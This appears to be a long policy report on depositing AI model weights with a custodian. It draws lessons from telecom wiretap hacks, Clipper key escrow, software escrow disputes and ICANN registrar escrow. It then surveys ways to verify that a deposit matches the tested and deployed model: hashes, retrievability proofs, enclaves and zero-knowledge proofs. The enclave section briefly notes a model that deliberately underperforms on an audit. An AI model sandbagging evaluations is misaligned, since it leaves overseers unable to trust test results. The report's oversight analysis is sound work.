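A hack of American telecom companies tested the warning about concentrated targets in 2024. US law requires telephone companies to help the police with wiretaps, and the companies have built systems to do so. The Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon got into at least nine American telecom providers and, at several of them, into the systems that hold wiretap requests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed in a joint statement that the hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered requests. A foreign intelligence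 service could use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its agents the Americans had discovered.

Investigators did not establish that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems built for the police. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024) reported that, according to a senior FBI official, those systems were not necessarily the way in. At two of the companies, the hackers were already exploring other parts of the network before they moved to the wiretap system. No escrowed keys were involved. The case is therefore good evidence that spies already inside a network will seek out a system built for lawful access, but weak evidence that they can use such a system to get in.

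According to EPIC (2025), a privacy group, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that the wiretap law obliges phone companies to protect this sensitive information. The commission later rolled back safeguards it had adopted after the hacks. By September 2026, senators were proposing a voluntary framework with independent certification (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*). Something similar could happen with model weights. Congress could require developers to deposit them with a custodian, and a later regulator could relax the security rules while the custodian still held them.

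### Where weights are easier to hold than keys

Much of the 1998 objection falls away once access can be open, limited and slow.

Wiretaps have to be secret because a suspect who knew about one would stop talking. A deposited checkpoint stays the same even if its developer learns that investigators have opened it, so the custodian can tell the developer about every request. The developer, which has the most to lose from a leak, can then watch for misuse and object.

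Weight escrow would also involve far fewer deposits than key escrow. If ten developers each deposited ten checkpoints a year, the custodian would receive a hundred files a year. Including models in internal use would raise that figure, perhaps to thousands, but not to billions. Only a few officials would be entitled to request a file, so the custodian's staff could know them personally. Abelson and colleagues considered such familiarity a real safeguard within a business, but one that could not work for thousands of police forces.

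Speed matters little in an accident investigation, which may last months. The custodian could keep the files on disconnected drives, divide the key among several people and wait a week for a court to confirm a request. In this respect, the floppy disks and double-locked safes of 1994 are a better model than the government's planned replacement, which would have sent the key shares over a network and let police start decrypting within two hours.

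That advantage depends on the purpose of the deposit. A custodian that had to keep a service running after the developer collapsed would need the weights loaded on connected machines, or ready to load at short notice. This would bring back much of the risk that the cryptographers warned about.

Key escrow also preserved secrets that would otherwise have disappeared, since a phone can destroy its session key when the call ends. A developer, however, has to keep a model's weights for as long as it offers the model, so depositing a current model's weights creates a second copy but does not make the secret last longer.

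Clipper's commercial failure is a poor guide to how a compulsory scheme would fare. People who wanted a secure phone could choose another product, but a frontier developer facing the daily fines in S. 2938 would have little choice. A voluntary scheme would be more like Clipper, because the developer would bear the expense and the risk of theft while most of the benefit went to others. Even a compulsory scheme would not cover anyone outside the law's reach. Criminals could buy a phone without the chip, and today anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3.

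### Where weights are harder

Stealing model weights would do more harm than stealing a Clipper unit key. A stolen unit key could decrypt the calls of only one device, and the thief also needed recordings of those calls. The owner could protect future calls by replacing the device. A thief with readable weights can use them without any recordings, and the developer cannot stop the stolen copies from working by replacing the model.

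Since a custodian might hold models from every leading developer, it may be fairer to compare a breach with the theft of the whole Clipper database. That would also have been a disaster, because the government would have had to replace every chip, and a spy agency with years of recorded calls could have listened to them. But the database contained only keys, so the thief would still have needed the recordings. A custodian with unencrypted weights holds the secret itself. If it holds only encrypted weights and others hold shares of the key, its position is much closer to that of the 1994 agencies.

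The jurisdiction problem applies almost unchanged to AI models. If the United States required a copy of every American frontier model, other countries where the developer does business could demand their own. Each additional copy would give thieves another target, and the model would be only as secure as its least protected copy.

Abelson and colleagues noted in 1998 that the government's specifications focused on the easier problem of ensuring that officials could get the keys and neglected the harder one of keeping everyone else out. S. 2938 has the same gap because it has no rules on storage. Abelson and colleagues also pointed out that a key holder might relax its security, go bankrupt or be bought by a competitor, and could still decrypt its customers' data. A sale to an AI company would be especially awkward for a private custodian of weights.

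Blaze's forged field has a close counterpart in weight escrow. The checksum could confirm that a field was well formed, but not that the police could use it to decrypt the call. A hash has a similar limit, because a developer could deposit an older, milder checkpoint with a valid hash. A longer hash would not help, since the developer would be hashing the wrong file and would not have to guess anything. Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, found that two cooperating users could defeat Clipper even if it had a proper integrity check.

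A custodian of weights could detect a fake deposit more easily than the police could detect a forged Clipper field. The police took no part in the call, so they would have discovered the forgery only when they tried to open the field. The custodian receives the deposit directly, possibly months before anyone needs it, and can reject it. It can also run the model and compare its answers with those of the public service. To do that, it needs either a readable copy or a machine that can run the model without exposing the weights. Keeping a readable copy for these checks would make the custodian a more attractive target for theft.

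## What goes wrong when software source code is held in escrow?

Companies have deposited source code with custodians for decades, and the lawyers who advise them worry less about theft than about whether the deposit will be useful. It can be outdated or incomplete, and the supplier can dispute whether the custodian should release it. A custodian of model weights would have the same problems even if the weights were never stolen.

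### The ordinary contract

Software escrow usually rests on two contracts. The first is the licence or maintenance agreement between the customer and the supplier. The second appoints the escrow company (the agent) and sets out what it must store and when it must release it. The customer, the supplier and the agent normally all sign the second contract, but if many customers use the same program, the supplier and the agent may sign it without them (Lee, 2015, *Giving meaning to source code escrow agreements*).

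Kilpatrick Townsend's *Software source code escrow agreements*, a law firm's practice note, recommends depositing everything that "a reasonably technical person" would need to run, maintain and change the program independently. That means the source code, the runnable program, the scripts that build the program from the source code, and the documentation. The supplier should send a new copy whenever the program changes. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, advises customers to make sure the deposit stays current and that somebody, usually the agent, tests it regularly.

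Escrow agents offer several levels of testing. In the simplest test, the agent opens the files and compares them with a list. In a more thorough test, the agent builds the program from the deposited source code on a clean machine. In the most thorough, the agent also runs the result and compares it with the program the customer uses. A customer who pays only for the simplest test learns that the files exist, but not whether anyone could build a working program from them.

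*Understanding Software Escrows* (2022), a brochure from the escrow provider EscrowTech, lists bankruptcy and failure to maintain the program as typical release conditions. A customer that believes one of these has occurred writes to the agent. Under several contracts collected by Law Insider, the supplier then has ten business days to object in writing that the condition has not occurred or that it has fixed the problem. If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the deposit until the two sides send joint instructions, the dispute procedure ends or a court makes an order.

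The supplier can therefore stop a release, at least for a while, with one letter. It is reasonable for the agent to hold the material, since it cannot judge who is right and could be liable for giving away a trade secret. An AI developer could use the same clause to delay a release, which would hurt customers waiting for a service to be restored more than it would hurt accident investigators.

### When the supplier goes bankrupt

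A gap in US law could once make a deposit worthless when the software vendor went bankrupt, which is when the customer was meant to rely on it. A bankrupt company may "reject" a contract that both sides still have to perform, if the court approves. It then stops performing, and the other side can claim damages like any other creditor.

The leading case is the Fourth Circuit's *Lubrizol Enterprises, Inc. v. Richmond Metal Finishers, Inc.* (1985). Richmond had licensed a metal-coating process to Lubrizol, then went bankrupt and rejected the licence. The court held that the rejection ended Lubrizol's rights in the technology (Meisler, Esteves and colleagues, 2018, *Trademarks & Section 365(n)*). By the same logic, a hospital could have received the source code of its patient records program from the escrow agent but had no right to use it.

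A Senate report quoted by the law firm Skadden (2010) warned that such decisions threatened "an end to the system of licensing of intellectual property". In 1988 Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. Under the section, reproduced in Cooley's *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2008), a customer whose bankrupt supplier rejects a licence can either treat the licence as terminated or keep its rights and go on paying for them. A customer that keeps its rights can also collect the material from an escrow agent if its contract allows that.

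The protection does not let the customer make the bankrupt company carry out its other promises, such as fixing faults. The customer keeps its rights only as they stood immediately before the bankruptcy case began, and gets nothing the supplier creates later, according to FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use*. The law firm Finnegan concludes that "you cannot retain rights you never had", and advises customers to obtain, at the start, a licence to the source code that takes effect if they later gain access to it. If the contract only promises to grant a licence after bankruptcy, that licence may come too late.

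A condition that releases the source code when the supplier goes bankrupt may be unenforceable, because US courts generally don't enforce terms that end or change a contract only because one side has gone bankrupt. It is safer to make the release depend on the supplier's failure to repair the program within a set time.

Section 365(n) would probably cover secret model weights, because the U.S. Congress defined intellectual property to include trade secrets. But it would do little for most of a developer's customers, who only have permission to send questions to a model. That permission is useless once the servers are off. A customer could continue with the deposited copy only if its contract already included a licence to run the weights. A regulator or accident investigator is not a licensee, so its right to a deposit would have to come from somewhere else.

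### FilmFlex and the useless file

Court cases about releasing source code from escrow are rare, according to *Source code escrow*, a note by the law firm Fieldfisher on one such case. That case concerned FilmFlex, a British company that streamed films for customers such as Virgin Media. Another company, Piksel, built and maintained the streaming software.

FilmFlex and Piksel signed a services agreement in June 2012. It entitled FilmFlex to the source code if Piksel became insolvent, changed owners or seriously broke the agreement, or if FilmFlex appointed another company to work on the software. Later that year they signed an escrow agreement on the standard terms of the agent, NCC. Its release conditions were narrower and did not include the appointment of another company.

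FilmFlex asked for the latest code in September 2014, and Piksel sent a file that FilmFlex called functionally useless. In November FilmFlex appointed a new developer and demanded the code again. Piksel argued that the later escrow agreement had replaced the broader conditions. The services agreement also gave FilmFlex "access" to the code, but Piksel argued that this meant FilmFlex could look at the code, not have a copy.

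The judge found for FilmFlex on every point. Lee reports that the judge thought FilmFlex was unlikely to have kept its right to hire another developer while giving up the code that developer would need. The judge also interpreted "access" according to its purpose. The agreement allowed FilmFlex to modify the software, which it could not do just by looking at the code. Piksel had to give FilmFlex a copy it could keep, change and pass to someone else, and had to get NCC's copy released as well.

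In *Filmflex Movies Ltd v Piksel Ltd*, even a customer with a strong case had to wait about five months between the first request and the ruling. The dispute was already before a judge on 3 December (Barling, 2014), and the court then ordered an expedited trial, which took place in mid-February (Rose, 2015). Throughout this period, Piksel was still in business and able to supply the code.

A similar dispute could arise over the NSA's "access" to model weights under Senator Warner's bill. An American court would not have to follow an English one, but if it also considered the purpose of that access, the meaning of "access" would depend on what the agency had to do.

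### Voting machines in North Carolina

Escrow becomes harder when a government imposes it on an industry. In 2004 North Carolina lost more than 4,000 votes because voting machines accepted more ballots than they could store, according to eWeek's *North Carolina Certifies Voting Machine Vendors*. The next year, the state passed a law requiring manufacturers to deposit their software with an independent agent.

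The North Carolina General Assembly's law, *§ 163-165.9A. Voting systems*, is unusually thorough. It covers "all software that is relevant to functionality, setup, configuration, and operation", including source code, build scripts and instructions for compiling. The manufacturer must report any change to the deposited items, and its chief executive must swear that the deposit matches the machines in use and ensure that it continues to match. A wilful breach is a felony, and the elections board can also impose a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation.

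Diebold had already deposited its own code for North Carolina, where about 20 counties used its machines, but it did not have the source code for Microsoft Windows, which the machines ran on. The law also required a list of the programmers responsible, which Diebold thought could include everyone at Microsoft who had worked on Windows.

Diebold asked the elections board what to do. The board replied that manufacturers should deposit all "available" software and explain what was missing. But the law did not contain the word "available", so a prosecutor might not accept the board's answer. On 4 November 2005, the day bids were due, Diebold asked a court for protection and received a temporary order.

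At a hearing three weeks later, the company's lawyer warned that none of the three remaining manufacturers was likely to be able to comply (Wake County Superior Court, *Motions Hearing Before the Honorable Narley L. Cashwell*, 2005). The judge replied, "That ain't my problem," and suggested that the legislature should have thought of it. He dismissed the case because there was no actual dispute yet, and did not decide whether the law covered Windows.

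Three days later the board certified Diebold anyway, according to the digital-rights group EFF, which had opposed the company in court. EFF sued the board over the certification and lost. But Diebold still had to complete its deposit by 22 December, and it withdrew that day, leaving one manufacturer cleared to sell machines (Robertson, 2005, *Diebold withdraws as N.C. voting equipment vendor; only one left*, Associated Press).

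People disagreed at the time about whether the law was impossible to obey or Diebold was making excuses. Computerwoche's *EFF files suit over e-voting in N.C* quotes a Diebold spokesman as saying the state had concluded that no manufacturer could comply. Diebold's rival ES&S said it could comply, according to EFF's *Board of Elections Ignores Rules to Escrow Code, Identify Programmers*. ES&S had an obvious reason to sound confident, and it is unclear how it would have dealt with other companies' code in its own machines.

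An AI developer would have the same problem with a law that demanded "all software". It can deposit its weights, but running them may require chip drivers owned by Nvidia and programs owned by a cloud company. A workable law would require developers to deposit what they may lawfully copy and to identify the exact version and owner of everything else. The law itself should spell this out, because a developer facing criminal penalties cannot safely rely on a regulator's informal answer.

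The sworn statement is worth copying, because S. 2938 would not require anyone at the developer to check and sign for the checkpoint it sent. Someone could still swear falsely, so a technical check is also needed to confirm that the deposit is the model in use.

### The domain names that nobody had deposited

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system, had a deposit rule for registrars for years but did not put it into practice. Registrars are the companies, accredited by ICANN, that sell domain names such as example.com. If one collapses, its customers need someone else to have a record of which names they own.

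Registrars' contracts required them to deposit their customer databases on a schedule that ICANN would set. Under the plan in ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow* (2001), registrars would send encrypted copies every week, and the agent would check the format and count the records. The agent would need to keep only the four latest deposits, and would release them to ICANN if the registrar lost its accreditation. ICANN later marked the plan "not implemented".

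In 2006, customers of the domain name registrar RegisterFly began to complain that it was failing to renew their names. Its owners were fighting over the company. RegisterFly had at least 100,000 customers and about a million names, and customers reportedly lost hundreds, possibly thousands, of those names, according to ICANN's *Registerfly and Registrars* (2007).

ICANN had never collected RegisterFly's data and now needed it. On 21 February 2007 it told RegisterFly to let it copy the records and to send data to ICANN or an escrow agent. Six days later it sent two employees to the company's offices, where they were refused entry. RegisterFly's lawyers wrote that the refusal "should not be construed as my client's unwillingness to cooperate", in a letter quoted by ICANN (2007).

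A court ordered RegisterFly in April to hand over the data and in May found it in contempt for not fully complying. A business deal rescued most of the customers. On 29 May, 97 days after the demand for the records, the registrar GoDaddy agreed to take over more than 850,000 domain names (ICANN, 2007).

A deposit would have removed the need to fight over the data, but it might not have identified the domain owners, even with the right format and number of records. Many customers had paid for a proxy service, which put its own name in the public register to protect their privacy. Levine (2007), in *Registerfly victims really stuck*, quotes a news report in which ICANN blamed these services for much of the data it lacked.

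The release condition would also have caused trouble. ICANN's plan allowed release of the deposit once a registrar's accreditation ended, but RegisterFly demanded arbitration when ICANN tried to end its accreditation. RegisterFly's right to contest the findings could have kept the deposit closed, even though its misconduct was the reason to open it. ICANN (2007) explained at the time that it could not transfer all of RegisterFly's customers to another registrar while RegisterFly remained accredited.

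*Implementation of Registrar Data Escrow Program* (de Saint Géry, 2007) reports that in November 2007 ICANN hired Iron Mountain to hold the data and planned to enrol every registrar within six months. The escrow rule had existed on paper since at least 2001, but ICANN put it into effect only after a public failure.

### How often do deposits fail?

There is no reliable public figure for how many software deposits are incomplete or impossible to build. Most of the available numbers come from escrow companies, which also sell deposit testing and so benefit when failure rates look high. These companies mainly see the deposits that someone has paid to test, which may be the most complicated ones. SCL's *Investing in business continuity*, a guide for technology lawyers, tells customers to insist on complete, current and verified deposits. This advice shows that lawyers take the risk seriously,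 but it doesn't measure how often deposits fail.

ICANN's records are better evidence of whether depositors obey the rule at all. ICANN reports that in 2025 it sent registrars ten formal breach notices and cited four registrars for failing to deposit data. Four is a small number in an industry that already had over 850 registrars in 2007. However, the figure includes only cases that reached a formal notice, and a registrar can deposit on time and still send poor data.

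The registrars that stop depositing also tend to be the ones in trouble. In January 2026 ICANN terminated a Hong Kong registrar with about 1,200 names for unpaid fees and other breaches. Murphy (2026), in *“Lowest Price Guaranteed!” $48 .com registrar canned*, reported that ICANN also alleged the company had not been making deposits, which complicated the transfer of its customers. In August ICANN ended the accreditation of another registrar, IPIP, whose faults also included unpaid fees and missing deposits, according to CircleID. A low average failure rate is not very reassuring if the failures are concentrated among the companies whose deposits are most likely to be needed.

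Changing the custodian can also interrupt deposits. *Decades-old US registrar gets a spanking* (Murphy, 2025) describes an American registrar, accredited for over 20 years, that had apparently failed to move its deposits from NCC to a new agent, DENIC. Murphy had recently seen the same failure at other registrars. A custodian of model weights would need to keep accepting and storing deposits until its replacement had received and tested them.

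### What a usable model deposit would contain

A file of weights alone would be even less useful than source code without build scripts. The custodian also needs the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model reads. With the wrong tokenizer, the model produces obvious nonsense. A missing safety filter is more dangerous because the model would still run well, and investigators might blame it for an answer that the real service would have blocked.

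How often the developer must update the deposit, and which versions the custodian should keep, depend on the deposit's purpose. ICANN's plan to keep only the four latest weekly copies made sense for a registrar, whose customers want the current data. For accident investigations, the custodian should also keep earlier versions, and the developer should make a deposit whenever it changes the model in use, not just on fixed dates. Settings and filters may change far more often than weights, but most are small files that the developer can send separately without copying terabytes each time.

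A usable deposit would contain:

- the weights of each version covered by the rule, with its hash and the dates when it was in use;
- the model's architecture and tokenizer;
- the code that runs the model, with a list of outside software by owner and exact version;
- the settings, including the standing instructions and any rules for sending questions to different models;
- the safety filters, with their own weights and the thresholds at which they block an answer;
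- a description of the hardware, including the type and number of chips and how the model is divided among them;
- some test questions with the answers the developer obtained;
- instructions that an engineer from outside the company has followed successfully on a clean machine;
- a signed statement from a senior executive that lists anything missing.

Some of what shaped a model's behaviour will still be missing. If an AI agent caused harm after reading a web page, the page may have changed since, and the developer never owned it. Investigators would have to use logs to reconstruct what the agent read.

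They would also need people who can run the model. FilmFlex had hired a replacement developer before it won its case, and many firms can maintain streaming software. Far fewer engineers have run a frontier model across dozens of chips, and many of them work for the depositor's competitors. The judge's order let FilmFlex pass the code to any third party, and an AI developer would be right to fear a similar order. The escrow agreement should therefore name acceptable outside experts in advance, or at least exclude competitors' employees, and the custodian should pay some of the eligible experts to practice restarting the model.

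The release conditions need as much care as the files. If a developer and a regulator agree to open the deposit when the model "causes a serious accident", the developer could object that nobody has yet proved the model was the cause, and investigators may need the model to prove it. They would do better to choose events that an outsider can confirm without opening the deposit, such as a court order, the end of the developer's business, or the developer's failure to produce a specified version within 14 days of a formal request. Under the last condition, the deposit would stay closed whenever the developer cooperated.

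## How can anyone check that the deposit is the model that was tested and used?

A deposit can contain every listed file and run perfectly but still be the wrong model. Investigators need to know that the custodian's weights are the same ones that testers examined and the public used. Companies have previously given testers one product and customers another, sometimes fairly openly and sometimes fraudulently.

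### Substituted models and substituted pills

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, a version named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on LMArena, a website that ranks models by having people vote for the better of two answers. Users who tried the official release noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the model on the leaderboard.

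The Llama 4 model on LMArena's leaderboard was different from the one Meta released. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the leaderboard version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head votes, which showed that the customized version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

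Meta had given some indication of the difference. The version's name included the word "Experimental", and the launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, credited the leaderboard score to "an experimental chat version". But many people assumed that the score belonged to the model they could download. When LMArena tested that model, it ranked below several older rivals, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. One user's post, quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, put it in 32nd place.

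A custodian that had received the downloadable Maverick would have held a genuine, working Meta model, but not the one that earned the score.

Drug regulators dealt with deliberate substitution more than thirty years ago. The maker of a generic drug has to show that its product delivers the active ingredient to the body in the same way as the brand-name version, and it often hires an outside laboratory to run the comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that, in several cases, a company had sent the laboratory disguised brand-name products instead of its own, so the laboratory was comparing the brand-name drug with itself and the "generic" was bound to pass.

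FDA's *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993) made permanent a rule introduced in 1990. Whoever runs the study must keep reserve samples of both products, normally for at least five years after the drug's approval. The company must send enough for the study and the reserve together, and the laboratory picks the reserve at random, so the company cannot prepare special samples for the regulator. Some commenters wanted the manufacturer to store the samples because laboratories and hospitals might lack the space. FDA refused because the manufacturer could swap or alter them, but it let laboratories hire an independent storage company.

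The samples remain useful even after the drug expires. Generic and brand-name pills usually contain different binders and fillers, so a chemist can still tell which one the laboratory received. But compliance has been patchy. FDA's *Retention Samples* lists missing samples among the most common findings of the agency's inspections.

The rule suggests that the tester, rather than the developer, should make the deposit. If the NSA tested a model's weights under Senator Warner's bill, it could seal a copy for the custodian when the tests ended, or at least record the hash. The developer then couldn't substitute a different model for the deposit. But the developer could still have given the NSA a different model from the one it later released, so someone would also have to compare the tested weights with those in use. A tester who only sends questions through an interface, as LMArena's voters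 do, has no weights file to deposit.

### Comparing hashes

If a tester hashes the weights it has just tested, and the custodian later gets the same hash from the deposit, the two files are, for practical purposes, certain to be identical. This check takes little computation. But what a match proves depends on where the first hash came from. If the developer supplies both the file and the hash, a match proves only that the file has not changed since the developer hashed it, not that anyone ever tested that file or offered it to the public.

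Hashes can also differ because the developer saved the same weights in a different order or split them among a different number of files. The tester, the developer and the custodian therefore have to agree on a file format before anyone calculates a hash.

If the files stay with the developer, a regulator may want to check every few months that they still exist. Asking for the ordinary hash again would not prove this, because the developer could have kept the 64-character hash after deleting the two terabytes of weights.

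### Proving that a file still exists

*PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) begins with a simple remedy, mixing a secret key into the hash. Before the file goes into storage, the checker hashes it with the key and records the result. Later, the checker reveals the key and asks the holder to compute the same hash, which requires the whole file. Each key works only once, since the holder could save the answer, so the checker needs to prepare a key for every future check.

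Juels and Kaliski consider this too burdensome for a large archive, because the holder has to read the entire file each time. For a single model, the burden is modest. A machine reading 500 megabytes a second would finish a two-terabyte checkpoint in just over an hour, and the keys and hashes for ten years of monthly checks would take up a few kilobytes. The same machine would need 100 days to read the 4,320 terabytes of hourly checkpoints from a 90-day training run.

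A proof of retrievability avoids reading everything by testing randomly chosen blocks of the file. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, work through the example of a file of 10,000 blocks, of which the holder has lost or damaged 1 percent. A random block has a 99 percent chance of being intact. If the checker asks about 460 blocks, the chance that all of them are intact is:

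0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.01

If 1 percent of the file is missing, a checker who tests 460 randomly chosen blocks detects the loss about 99 percent of the time. The number of blocks needed depends on the fraction of the file that is missing and hardly at all on the file's size. A two-terabyte checkpoint split into one-megabyte blocks has two million of them, but the holder still reads only 460 megabytes for this check.

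Random checks are poor at finding small losses. If one block in two million is missing, 460 random checks have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting it. Small losses matter for an encrypted deposit because, as Ateniese and colleagues point out, changing a single bit may destroy an encrypted file. Adding redundant data, called an error-correcting code, solves this by letting the holder rebuild a few missing blocks. A holder who has lost too much to rebuild will then almost certainly fail the random checks. Juels and Kaliski estimate that the additions can make a file as little as 15 percent larger, which would turn two terabytes into 2.3.

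In Juels and Kaliski's main scheme, the checker encrypts the file and hides random check blocks in it before giving it to the holder. The holder cannot tell these blocks from the rest, so it has to keep everything. If a developer prepared its own file, it would know where the check blocks were and could delete all the others. An auditor would therefore have to prepare the file, perhaps on the developer's premises, and keep the key.

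Juels and Kaliski acknowledge that a holder can pass the check and then refuse to release the file.

A proposal called proof of retention would apply this method to retired AI models. The developer would register a fingerprint of the weights when it archived them, then regularly publish a short proof that it still had the matching file. Anyone could check the proof without learning anything about the weights. Its supporters argue that this is strictly safer than escrow because it never creates another copy.

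They are right about theft, but if the developer erased the file, the public would learn of the loss only when the proofs stopped.

The proposal also describes a more basic gap. A developer could register a file full of zeros and preserve it for decades, and all the proofs would be valid. An outside auditor therefore has to confirm at the start that the registered file is a real model, and preferably that it is the model in use.

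An auditor who can run the file can easily rule out a file of zeros, and can compare its answers with those of the public service. LMArena's users did this informally when they noticed the missing emojis. A stricter comparison is harder because two identical copies of a model may give different answers to the same question. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that the usual arithmetic rounds results slightly differently depending on the software and on how many requests the computer handles together. These differences can change a word, which can then alter everything after it. Solberg describes a method called TOPLOC that allows for this. The service records a fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations, and a checker who has the weights repeats the work and looks for an approximate match. A custodian with readable weights could do this, which is one advantage of a full deposit over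 a hash.

### Testing inside an enclave

A hardware enclave can link a test result to the model's weights without revealing the weights to the tester. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the developer and the auditor do not need to trust each other, as long as both trust the maker of the hardware.

The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test program and the questions. A computer then starts an enclave from software that anyone can inspect. The enclave creates a new encryption key, and the hardware signs a statement identifying the running software and its key. After checking that statement, the developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions. The enclave decrypts everything, calculates the hashes and runs the test. It releases only the overall score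 and a signed record linking that score to the hashes of the weights, the program and the questions. The record goes into a public log.

A custodian could then compare the deposit's hash with the one in the log. If they match, the deposit is the model that got the score. This check would catch a wrong upload by the developer's engineers, whether accidental or deliberate.

The system can also cover the public service. The developer runs the service in another enclave, which shuts down if the weights do not match the audited hash, and the hardware signs each answer. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose operator could show in court, after an accident, that an audited model had been driving. If the model had also been deposited, the court could have an expert run it again.

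The prototype used Amazon's Nitro enclaves and Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, each compressed to four bits. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising text and responding to toxic messages. For comparison, they ran the same model with 16-bit weights on an ordinary GPU, the type of chip normally used for AI.

| | Enclave, 4-bit weights | GPU, 16-bit weights |
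|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's own figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of running the model on an ordinary processor with no enclave.

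Most of the expense came from running the model without a GPU, since Nitro enclaves cannot use one. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a suitable GPU to cost as little as five times the normal amount. At that price, a frontier developer could easily afford a test of a few million tokens. But they noted that in 2025 these GPU enclaves could not split a model across several chips, and a two-terabyte model needs at least 25. The prototype therefore shows that the method works on a small model, but not how well it would work on a frontier model.

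Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on enclaves from several makers, so that each party can choose which one to trust. This makes it harder to pass off a false result, but it also makes a leak more likely, because a thief could get the weights by breaking any one of the enclaves.

The hardware confirms only that a particular program ran on particular weights. The record can be genuine even if the test was useless because the questions were far too easy or the model deliberately underperformed.

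### Proving a result mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. It proves mathematically that a calculation was done correctly and reveals nothing about the calculation's secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use such proofs for test scores. The developer commits to its weights, runs the model on public questions and publishes proofs that those weights produced the answers. Anyone can check the proofs without seeing the weights.

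Proving times have fallen quickly. An older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with seven billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Solberg's system, Sable, takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights, and this costs 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving a test of 500 such sequences would take about 13 hours and cost $32. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after roughly 20,000 proofs.

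Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights, and Solberg reports that it handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip. By default, each proof confirms only one token, the one the model ranks highest after a given text. That would be enough for a multiple-choice test with one-letter answers, but a long answer about building a weapon would need FlashProve's optional check of every token, which is less strict.

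Committing to a frontier model's weights would also take time and storage, but not enough to deter a large developer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested models of up to 13 billion weights, and the commitment took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights would take 34 to 39 hours. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a system for commercial services in which the developer commits to the weights once, when it publishes the model. The system needs 32 to 64 bytes of extra storage per weight, or 32 to 64 terabytes for a trillion weights.

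Unlike enclaves, these proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, so the developer has to convert the model first, and the proof applies to the converted version. For Sable's main test model, the converted version's next token matched the original's at only 86.3 percent of positions. Unless the developer serves the converted version to the public, the proof covers a model that is similar but not identical to the one people use.

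### Huawei's source code

The UK government spent a decade trying to match inspected software to deployed products, with the cooperation of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined the company's source code for weaknesses. The centre had 38 employees by the end of 2018. Huawei owned it, but a board led by the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversaw it, and outside auditors checked its independence every year.

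British phone networks run binaries, the machine-readable programs that a compiler makes from source code. If the source code in Banbury was not the code that produced those binaries, the inspectors were studying the wrong software. So the centre tried to build the products from the source code itself and compare the results with what Huawei shipped. The two did not have to be identical, but the centre had to be able to explain any differences.

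The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported that after eight years it still could not be confident that the inspected code was the code in use. Huawei had supplied four products for a trial and had managed a repeatable build of one, a piece of broadband equipment. No British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their networks.

The causes were mostly untidiness. Build machines still contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some compilers were long out of date and could produce different binaries from the same code. Components with the same version number differed significantly. The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state was behind these defects. A developer can fail a matching test without trying to deceive anyone, and an inspector may find it hard to tell whether a failure was accidental or deliberate.

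By the next report, the centre had matched eight product builds, but the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) called this "a bespoke project, rather than a consistent output of Huawei's build process". Inspectors also had to examine five versions of one 5G base station, because Huawei had supplied different versions to the country's four operators. Huawei then promised to make such matching possible for all network products it sold in Britain from December 2020, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

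Weights should be much easier to match, because nobody has to compile them. A developer can copy the tested file to its servers, and a hash will show whether it arrived unchanged. But the code that runs the model has to be built, and an AI developer could have all of Huawei's problems with it. The developer may also prepare different versions of a model for different chips, as Huawei had five versions of its base station. A developer that wanted its deposits to pass inspection would need to keep orderly records from the beginning, since the centre found it very difficult to reconstruct them later.

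### What can change while the weights stay the same

Even when the hashes match, the model in the custodian's safe may behave differently from the one the public used.

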